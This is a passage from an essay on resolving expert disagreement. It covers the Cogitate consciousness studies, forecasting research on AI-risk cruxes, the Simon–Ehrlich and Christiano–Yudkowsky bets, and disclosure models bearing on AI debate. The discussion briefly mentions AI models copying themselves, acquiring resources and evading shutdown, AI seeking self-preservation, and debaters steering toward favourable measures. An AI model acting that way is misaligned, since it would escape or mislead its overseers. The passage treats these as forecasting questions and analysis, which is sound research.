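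Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch, writing for integrated information theory, accepted that the synchronization results did not support the theory. But they pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The research team had hoped for 50 patients but recruited 34 during the pandemic. With so few electrodes in the relevant areas, it had relaxed its rule about which ones to include. These are fair criticisms. Tononi and his colleagues also suggested that the prediction might hold at lower frequencies, but the low-frequency synchronization in these data was also brief.

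Ferrante and colleagues declared no winner. Each theory passed some tests and failed others. The team ranked the predictions by importance but had no formula for combining results across analyses and recording methods. It gave failed predictions more weight than successful ones, which counted against both theories. It also asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### Blaming the assumptions

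A theory of consciousness predicts what an electrode will record only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that participants notice when a picture disappears. If the prediction fails, the theory or one of the assumptions must be wrong, but we cannot determine which from the result alone.

Suppose a supporter is 90% sure of the workspace theory before the experiment. If the theory and the assumption are both true, the prefrontal response to a disappearing picture is certain to appear. If either is false, there is still a 20% chance that it will appear for some other reason. The supporter's confidence in the theory afterwards should depend on how sure they were of the assumption:

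| Confidence in the assumption beforehand | Confidence in the theory if the response appears | Confidence in the theory if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 31% |
| 60% | 97% | 78% |

If the predicted response appears, the assumption hardly matters. If it doesn't appear, someone who was 95% sure of the assumption should lose most of their confidence in the theory, while someone who was only 60% sure can keep most of theirs. Both are reasoning correctly. The problem arises when a supporter is 95% sure of the assumption before the experiment and settles on 60% after seeing the result.

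### Agreeing on what each result would mean

Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, calls this pattern a "one-way evidential ratchet", in which supporters credit a success to the whole theory but blame a failure on the assumptions. Chis-Ciure finds an example in Dehaene's comments on Cogitate. Dehaene said that the experiment could not test the mathematics behind integrated information theory, yet he treated the brief prefrontal response to each picture as confirmation of his own theory. The other camp likewise took the results as support for its general claim that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness, but said its failed prediction was quite possibly due to the shortage of electrodes.

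Chis-Ciure's remedy is the Measure Centrality Index 2.0, a table that researchers fill in before the experiment, with a row for every possible result, including an inconclusive one. In each row, they record which part of the theory the result would count against and what the theory's supporters have agreed to change. The first version, from 2024, covered only failures. The new one adds the "Reach Principle", under which a success supports part of a theory only if a matching failure would have counted against that part or a more basic one.

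A result can support a theory only if some other possible result would count against it. This follows from the fact that each theory's probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose integrated information theory gives sustained synchronization a 70% chance, brief synchronization 20% and no synchronization 10%, while a rival theory gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. Integrated information theory gives sustained synchronization 40 percentage points more than the rival does, so it must give the other two results 40 points less in total. In this example, either of those results would count against it.

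For a repeat of the synchronization test, the two camps might agree on a table like this:

| Result | What it would count against | What supporters of integrated information theory would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained synchronization | Nothing in the theory | Claim support for their account of the posterior cortex, but not for phi |
| Brief or no synchronization, with enough electrodes | Their account of the posterior cortex | Revise it and test the new version on new data |
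| Sustained synchronization, but only at low frequencies | The account, if it specifies high frequencies | Change the frequency and test it on new data |
| Too few working electrodes | Nothing | Repeat the experiment |

Cogitate had no such table. Its final pass-or-fail criteria did not restrict the frequency of the predicted synchronization, but the published article describes the prediction as one about high frequencies. The criteria also required synchronization for pictures of every duration, while the detailed plan excluded those shown for half a second. The two sides could argue about both ambiguities afterwards.

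Chis-Ciure concludes that if the data were good enough, the failed prediction counts against the theory's account of the posterior cortex but not against phi. If Tononi and his colleagues are right about the electrodes, the failure does not count against any part of the theory. If the prediction had succeeded, they could have claimed support for the whole theory, because no agreement ruled that out.

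The index would make such claims easier to check, but the researchers would still have to agree on how many electrodes are enough. Supporters could also protect a theory by putting only a trivial part of it at risk, though everyone would be able to see this. And someone could still reject an assumption they had accepted earlier, as Dehaene did. They may be right to reject it, but the revised theory would need its own test, and the old version would still have failed.

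### Later collaborations

Another of the five projects will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to record from individual neurons, which the human study could not do. The researchers will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in monkeys and light that silences neurons in mice. Interfering with it can test whether it is necessary for consciousness, whereas Cogitate could only observe when it was active.

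The plan changes what the workspace theory predicts. A response to a disappearing stimulus is now only a "weak theoretical commitment", because the theory predicts one only if the animal is aware of the disappearance. The theory's supporters also now expect the workspace to keep information active, whereas for Cogitate they had expected it to go silent between bursts. These revisions are reasonable, but they mean a success in animals would not cancel the earlier failure. In a lecture from the same month as the plan, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as a key prediction of the theory.

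The new criteria also let both theories pass the test of whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary. The workspace theory passes if interfering with the prefrontal cortex changes how accurately a program can identify the stimulus from activity in the parietal cortex, farther back in the brain. In mice, the accuracy has to fall. Integrated information theory passes if the program can still identify the stimulus better than chance from activity in the parietal or sensory areas. If accuracy fell from 80% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%, both theories could pass.

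INTREPID, a third project, compares integrated information theory with two theories about how the brain predicts what it will sense. One of those two is based on active inference, the idea that people act to reduce their uncertainty about the world. This theory holds that what someone is conscious of can change only when they look for information, by moving their eyes or shifting their attention. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe a test of the theory in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. They were still collecting data in Australia and Germany when they wrote the paper.

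In the test, a moving pattern makes a stationary target fade from awareness. Participants in the active condition then look toward the place where they last saw it. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the display moves to give their eyes the same input. The active inference theory predicts that the target will reappear sooner in the active condition. Robinson and colleagues say that finding no difference would be strong evidence against the theory, but it might not settle the matter, since people who keep their eyes still can shift their attention, which is also active under the theory. Finding the predicted difference would be less informative, because the other two theories can accommodate it.

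INTREPID's researchers have each camp state how confident it is in each prediction, and will judge the theories only after combining all the experiments. If one camp gives a result a 90% chance and another gives it 60%, getting that result multiplies the odds in favor of the first camp's theory by 1.5. Not getting it multiplies the odds in favor of the second's by 4, so a camp takes a larger risk when it makes a confident prediction. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes the INTREPID experiment that puts integrated information theory at the most risk. That theory predicts that differences in the brain's wiring will distort how people experience space, even where there is no neural activity. INTREPID has a formula for weighing the results, which Cogitate lacked, but the answer will depend on how honestly the theorists stated their confidence.

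### Cost and the theories left untested

Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, object that each of these projects takes years and costs millions of dollars, while researchers have proposed more than two dozen theories of consciousness. One survey counted 29, which makes 406 possible pairs of theories. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues add that supporters can revise a theory after an unwelcome result, so a test may not eliminate it. Theorists also mean different things by "consciousness", so they may interpret the same brain activity differently.

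Researchers don't need to test every pair, because many theories share predictions. Cogitate's results also challenge some other theories that hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. But shared predictions make it harder to tell theories apart. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that such a test counts against a type of prediction, not a particular theory. In Zimmer's (2025) New York Times report on the results, the psychologist Joel Snyder made a similar criticism. Snyder was one of 124 signatories of an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The signatories complained that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. That is correct, and it limits what people can conclude from Cogitate, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results.

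### What an outside reader could learn

Hakwan Lau, another of the critics, told Zimmer that the results did not seem to have affected the theories. The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more positive. He said the best one can hope for from such a project is that "other people may change their minds".

An outside reader had some reason to do so. Someone who believed that the prefrontal cortex carries everything we are conscious of should now be less sure, because researchers could tell from its activity whether people saw a face but could hardly tell which way the face was turned. Someone who thought that seeing a picture requires sustained synchronization in visual areas should also be less sure, but only a little, because there were few electrodes. A reader can revise these beliefs about particular parts of the brain without deciding whether either theory is true, and can also see which of the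 supporters' explanations contradict something they had agreed to beforehand.

Other researchers can check some of this because the team has released its data, including the recordings described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. Most readers can't do that. They can see that 12 electrodes is far fewer than 472, but they have to rely on experts to judge whether 12 is enough, and the experts disagree.

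## Turning disagreements into forecasts and bets

When the Cogitate results came in, both camps could argue about ambiguities in the criteria they had approved. Forecasters try to prevent this by turning a dispute into a yes-or-no question with a date and a resolution rule, which is a procedure for deciding the answer.

Most of the difficulty in turning a disagreement into a forecast lies in the rule for settling it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) came from the Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock also belongs. It brought together people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The answer may not be known until 2100, so the researchers looked for questions that events would settle by 2030. One was whether METR, which tests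 AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory.

To count, the models must show these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. The organization running the tests decides how well they must perform, and if several organizations disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe. The answer still depends on judgment, but both sides know in advance who will make it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialized hardware. If so, the answer could be no even though the models had become dangerous in the other respects.

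A badly written question can fail to address the dispute. Both sides cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030, the typical participant on each side said the answer would make no difference. One participant thought such examples were easy to produce, and another wrote that a forecast was meaningless without knowing who would judge the examples.

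### Scoring a candidate crux

The institute has two measures of how useful a question is. Value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Value of discrimination is how far the answer should bring two people together. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain both measures. They use a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which for a yes-or-no question is

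KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the right probability is *p*, then KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is how much they should expect to lose by stating *q* instead. Let U be the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and let *c* be the event in the candidate crux. Then

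value of information = P(*c*) × KL(P(U | *c*) ‖ P(U)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(U | not *c*) ‖ P(U)).

P(U | *c*) is the person's probability for U if *c* happens. An event that would change their mind completely has little value of information if they are almost sure it won't happen.

For two people with probabilities *a* and *b*, the disagreement D is KL(*a* ‖ *b*) + KL(*b* ‖ *a*), and

value of discrimination = D now − [P(*c*) × D if *c* + P(not *c*) × D if not *c*].

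The two people usually disagree about P(*c*) as well, so the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds. Once they know the answer, they should disagree less if the result is positive and more if it is negative.

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 1%. The worried forecaster thinks some other event has a 50% chance, and the skeptic gives it 10%.

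| | Worried forecaster | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points | D (logarithms to base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 | 0.265 |
| If the event happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 | 0.212 |
| If it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 0.128 |

Both would learn from the answer. Its value of information is 0.0141 for the worried forecaster and 0.0028 for the skeptic. The skeptic's figure is lower partly because someone who is already 99% sure has less to learn. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to the worried forecaster and 0.024 to the skeptic. The answer provides 11% of that maximum for the skeptic and 6% for the worried forecaster.

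Whether the answer would reduce their disagreement depends on how we measure it. If the event happens, the gap between them grows from 19 to 24.5 percentage points. But the ratio of the worried forecaster's probability to the skeptic's falls from 20 to about five, so D falls. The geometric mean of their odds gives the event a 25% chance. The value of discrimination is then 0.265 − (0.25 × 0.212 + 0.75 × 0.128) = 0.116, or 44% of their disagreement. The expected gap in percentage points falls by only 30%, from 19 to 13.25. The institute prefers logarithms because it considers a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

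Each of them also expects the other to move more. The worried forecaster expects the skeptic to end up at 3% on average, because 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3. The skeptic expects the worried forecaster to fall to 12%. Neither expects their own forecast to change on average, since anyone who expected that should have changed it already. During a call, one of the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study noticed that he did expect his own forecast to change. He thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward, so he concluded that it was too low and multiplied it by ten.

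These measures depend on what people say would change their minds, and do not show whether the change would be an improvement. Nobody can check both halves of the prediction, because the event will either happen or not.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's follow-up grew out of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 participants, including 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war and other sources. The organizers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

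The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Critics offered several explanations. Some thought the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, or that participants had lost interest over the months. One participant had not noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. The institute designed a smaller, more intensive project to test these explanations.

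### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

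The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators led most of these calls and stepped in when discussions became hostile. Most skeptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts on AI risk.

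The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

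| Probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The discussion may explain only part of this shift, because three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them. Their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose slightly.

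### Why the two sides did not converge

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest is that the two sides had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Both sides reported, for example, that skeptics doubted theoretical arguments without real examples and thought it would be hard to kill everyone. The researchers call this moderate evidence against the explanation in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the match themselves and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. But a lack of time or information can hardly explain a more than hundredfold difference after eight weeks.

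The second explanation is that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. In that case, answering the right question should remove much of the disagreement. The best question was the one about METR, which was the strongest source of agreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together. To show how much it would help, Rosenberg and colleagues used the pair with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael.

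| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers calculate that the answer should remove 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 points, but this applies a percentage from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point. In either case, the question helps mainly because a no would reassure Yael, not because the two would move toward each other.

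The two sides also needed different evidence. Among questions due by 2030, each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. One skeptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that a change in their views would not be a reason to follow them. This question would probably increase the disagreement, because the likely answer is no, which would make the concerned group more worried.

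Even a clear difference in expectations may not be a crux. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The skeptics' median was 2%, and no skeptic's forecast was as high as the lowest in the concerned group. But ten participants said such growth would increase the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would reduce the risk, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought rapid growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

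There are reasons not to dismiss the second explanation entirely. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprising answers together. Some forecasts were also unstable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts when politicians began to pay attention.

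Better questions may also exist. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions from their answers. For a group of eight superforecasters, the questions due to resolve by 2030 had on average nine times the value of information of popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments failing to respond well, still reached only about 6% of the maximum value of information.

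The third explanation is that the two sides had different long-run expectations. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic not until 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

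This shows that the skeptics were not complacent about AI, and some of them described a 1% risk as high. But much of the agreement comes from asking a broader question over a longer period. For the same bad outcomes before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%. The difference in timing also mostly just describes the disagreement, since we would still want to know why one group expected everything to happen so much later.

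Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the two sides have different worldviews. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals when humans arrived. Each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The skeptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group thought humanity would survive only if many things went right.

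This fits what people wrote, but the project did not test it. The researchers suggest doing so in future work by checking whether the same people also split over theoretical arguments on a subject unrelated to AI. For now, the first two explanations look weak, and differences in how people weigh evidence are the most plausible remaining cause. That is discouraging for AI debate, because a judge who distrusts theoretical arguments from the start may barely change their opinion after a debate that ends with a checkable fact, even if the debaters are honest.

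### What events have settled so far

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. The Longterm Wiki entry *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports that, on questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

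The experts were therefore less surprised by AI progress, though they did not expect these outcomes either. This is some reason to trust their forecasts of AI capabilities more, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk, which also depends on what goals AI systems will have and how governments will respond. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the two groups often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction, which means that many of these questions could not have shown which group was right about the risk.

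At least one of the follow-up's 2030 questions also appears to have an answer. Participants estimated the chance that AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem on David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The question also requires a panel to find that AI supplied the key parts. Alpöge's own account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge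 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), supports this. He says he guided the approach but Claude was far ahead near the end. If the panel agrees, the question will resolve as yes, with the proof released more than three years before the deadline.

The median skeptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. If the answer is yes, the skeptics came closer on this question, whereas the experts had done better on the tournament's AI questions. Neither group expected the answer to change its forecast of catastrophe much. The skeptics' median forecast was 0.12% if the event happened and 0.10% if it did not. In the concerned group, the figures were 20% and 23.75%. If participants predicted their own reactions correctly, one of the most striking events on the list should therefore barely change the dispute. They had spent only about ten minutes on the question,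 so they may have been wrong. Asking them again, now that the proof exists, would be a useful test of whether people change their minds as they predict.

### Simon and Ehrlich

The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich came from a dispute about whether a growing population would run out of resources. Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. Simon argued that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find new supplies and substitutes, so resources eventually become cheaper. He challenged critics to bet against him on any raw materials and any date more than a year away.

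Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On September 29, 1980, they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

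The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990, Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. The rule for settling the bet used public prices, and nobody disputed who had won.

It is much less clear what the result showed about population and resources. Metal prices also depend on recessions, new mines and cartels. For example, an international agreement that had supported the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski examined how much Simon owed to luck by looking at other decades, and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of the ten-year bets starting from 1900 onward. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

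These later results do not prove Ehrlich right either. A metal can become more expensive because China is building cities, even if supplies are not running out, and famines in the 1970s did not reach the scale Ehrlich predicted. Simon's win was good evidence against the claim that population growth would push up metal prices in every decade. It is weak evidence about whether they would rise over a century, and almost no evidence about forests, fisheries or the climate.

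The two sides tried to arrange another bet in 1995, but this time they could not agree on what to measure. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air and less cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare, such as life expectancy. He compared their offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of how fast the athletes would run.

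Both sides could have won their preferred bets, since people can live longer while the planet gets warmer. An AI debater would have the same reason to steer the debate toward measurements that favor its answer. A judge who checks one of those measurements correctly still has to decide whether it was the right one to use.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who had worked on the early debate trials at OpenAI, disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected fairly steady progress, in which AI would have large effects on the economy before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought progress could be much more abrupt. In a long written exchange in late 2021, they struggled to find events in the next few years that they would predict differently.

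They did find one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where high school students attempt six problems over two days. In February 2022, Christiano published the terms. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the usual time limits. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

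These details mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems, including problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule selected problem 3, which the systems failed to solve. They also took up to three days on some problems and scored 28 points, one point short of gold.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Neither solved problem 6, which counted as that year's hardest under the rule. Yudkowsky therefore won on the main question, but he had not predicted the result. He had only said that the chance was above 16%, which was higher than Christiano's estimate.

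If an AI winning gold had a 16% chance on Yudkowsky's view and an 8% chance on Christiano's, the win roughly doubles the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now be about 67% confident in Yudkowsky's. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved toward Christiano's view by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, so the bet could move the odds further toward Yudkowsky than toward Christiano.

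Unlike most bettors, Christiano had said in advance how the outcome would change his view. An AI winning gold might raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%, though he would move less if it could not solve the hardest problems. Saying so in advance made it harder for him to explain the result away. It also shows that, for him at least, the bet mattered a good deal to the larger dispute but was far from enough to settle it.

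The result is also harder to interpret because AI came within a point of gold in 2024 before reaching it in 2025, which looks more like steady progress than a sudden jump. Christiano underestimated how fast the progress would be, but someone could accept this and still agree with him that there will be plenty of warning before AI becomes dangerous. A question about how fast AI improved from year to year would have tested that view more directly than a question about a medal.

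Christiano said that a larger set of bets would be better. Five independent results as strong as this one, all favoring the same side, would turn even odds into 32 to 1. The bets would have to be about different things, because five math contests would mostly test the same belief about AI and mathematics. They would also have to depend on the part of the dispute that people care about, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had found it hard to agree on even one bet.

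## How outside judges decide between two advocates

Metal prices settled the bet between Simon and Ehrlich, but people often have to act long before events settle a dispute. Courts deal with this by having an outsider hear both sides and decide, as AI debate does. Economists have worked out the conditions under which the outsider can be expected to learn the truth, and psychologists have compared courtroom procedures in the laboratory.

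### When rivals reveal the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can rely on information from people who want a particular decision. In their model, these people can withhold information but cannot falsify it.

Suppose a judge has to set a fair price for a used car. The car is worth $4,000 minus $1,000 for each fault. It has zero, one, two or three faults, with each number equally likely, and the seller has an inspection report that lists them.

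A suspicious judge can always price the car correctly after hearing only from the seller. If the car has no faults, the seller will show the report. The judge therefore takes silence to mean at least one fault, so a seller whose car has exactly one will also show the report, to stop the judge from suspecting more. A seller whose car has two faults will show it for the same reason. Only the seller of the worst car, which has three faults, gains nothing by showing the report, so the judge infers three faults from silence.

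A trusting judge does worse. If the seller doesn't show the report, this judge assumes the car is average and sets the price at $2,500. Sellers whose cars have two or three faults therefore keep the report to themselves and are paid up to $1,500 too much. But if the buyer also has a copy, the seller will show it when the car has no faults or one, and the buyer will show it when the car has two or three, so even the trusting judge sets every price correctly.

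Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state the general result that advocates reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts found that the judge has to know or suspect less when the advocates' interests are strongly opposed. When they aren't, competition may not be enough to protect an uninformed judge.

This depends on a report that nobody can forge. If the two sides could only make claims, the seller would always say the car had no faults and the buyer would always say it had three, and the judge would learn nothing. Somebody also has to gain from disclosing each fact. If the report shows that the car's exhaust breaks the law, but the buyer and the seller both want the sale to go through, neither will mention it. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975),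 saw the same weakness in trials. Both sides may prefer to keep a fact from the court, and a witness who is only allowed to answer a lawyer's narrow questions cannot bring it up.

Competition can even reduce disclosure. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients, and each can let patients find out whether its own drug works for them. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better. The other half will buy only a drug with more than a 50% chance of working. Each company sells to 25% of patients if both keep quiet and 34% if both disclose. But a company that discloses alone sells to only 20%, because most patients learn that its drug won't help them, and its rival sells to 40%. Each company does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies could reveal the same information about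 each other's drugs, each would want to show patients that its rival's drug won't help them.

AI debate resembles this last version because each debater can attack the other's case, and any fact that would change the verdict helps one of them. Verification is the harder condition to meet. Someone judging the car's price can read the report and knows what each fault costs, but a judge in an AI debate may not understand what a fact implies even after a debater discloses it.

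### Why two advocates may search harder

The inspection report already exists, but often somebody has to look for evidence. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that two advocates may be better than one neutral investigator in such cases.

Suppose a town may move its library to the north side, move it to the south side, or leave it where it is. One search has a 50% chance of finding strong evidence for the north side, and a second, independent search has a 50% chance of finding strong evidence for the south side. If the searches find evidence for only one side, the library moves there. If they find evidence for both or neither, it stays. The town cannot see how hard anyone searches, so it can base pay only on the decision.

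The town offers the investigator a bonus if the library moves, because an investigator who does nothing will never cause a move. Searching for evidence on one side gives the investigator a 50% chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides also gives a 50% chance, with a 25% chance of finding evidence only for the north and a 25% chance of finding it only for the south. The second search adds work without raising the chance of the bonus, because it may turn up evidence that cancels out what the first search found. *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) gives this cancelling as the reason to use competing agents.

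The town could instead hire an advocate for each side and pay each a bonus only if the library moves to their side. If both search, each has a 25% chance of a bonus, and an advocate who doesn't search has no chance. Any bonus worth more than four times the cost of a search is therefore enough to get both to search.

An investigator who wanted only the right answer would do both searches anyway. Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that the argument doesn't apply when information costs nothing to produce. Two AI debaters who have both read the same story already have the evidence, so any advantage of debate must have another source.

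Advocates can also give the judge a distorted sample of the evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who works from each side's most favorable evidence with an idealized neutral judge who averages all the evidence. Suppose nine witnesses say that a car was going 30 miles per hour and one says 60. If each advocate calls only the most helpful witness, a judge who splits the difference arrives at 45, while the average of all ten is 33. But the parties usually know more about the case than a neutral investigator, and Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither procedure is always better.

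### Courtroom procedures in the laboratory

In an adversarial trial, as in Britain and the United States, lawyers for each side find and present the evidence. In an inquisitorial trial, as in much of continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began to compare the two procedures in experiments at the University of North Carolina.

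Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisan lawyers look harder for evidence. They asked 104 law students to act as lawyers in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend during a tavern fight and pleaded self-defense. The students spent points to buy facts, and each new fact cost more than the last. Some students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. Others were neutral and had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers set the share of favorable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

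Partisans bought more facts than neutral students only when the evidence was against them. When just 25% of it was favorable, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues combined the students' selections in pairs to see what a judge would hear:

| Pair of lawyers | Favorable share presented when 50% of the facts found favor one side | When 25% do |
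|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 50% | 25% |
| Two partisans | 50% | 36% |
| A partisan for that side and a neutral lawyer | 60% | 33% |

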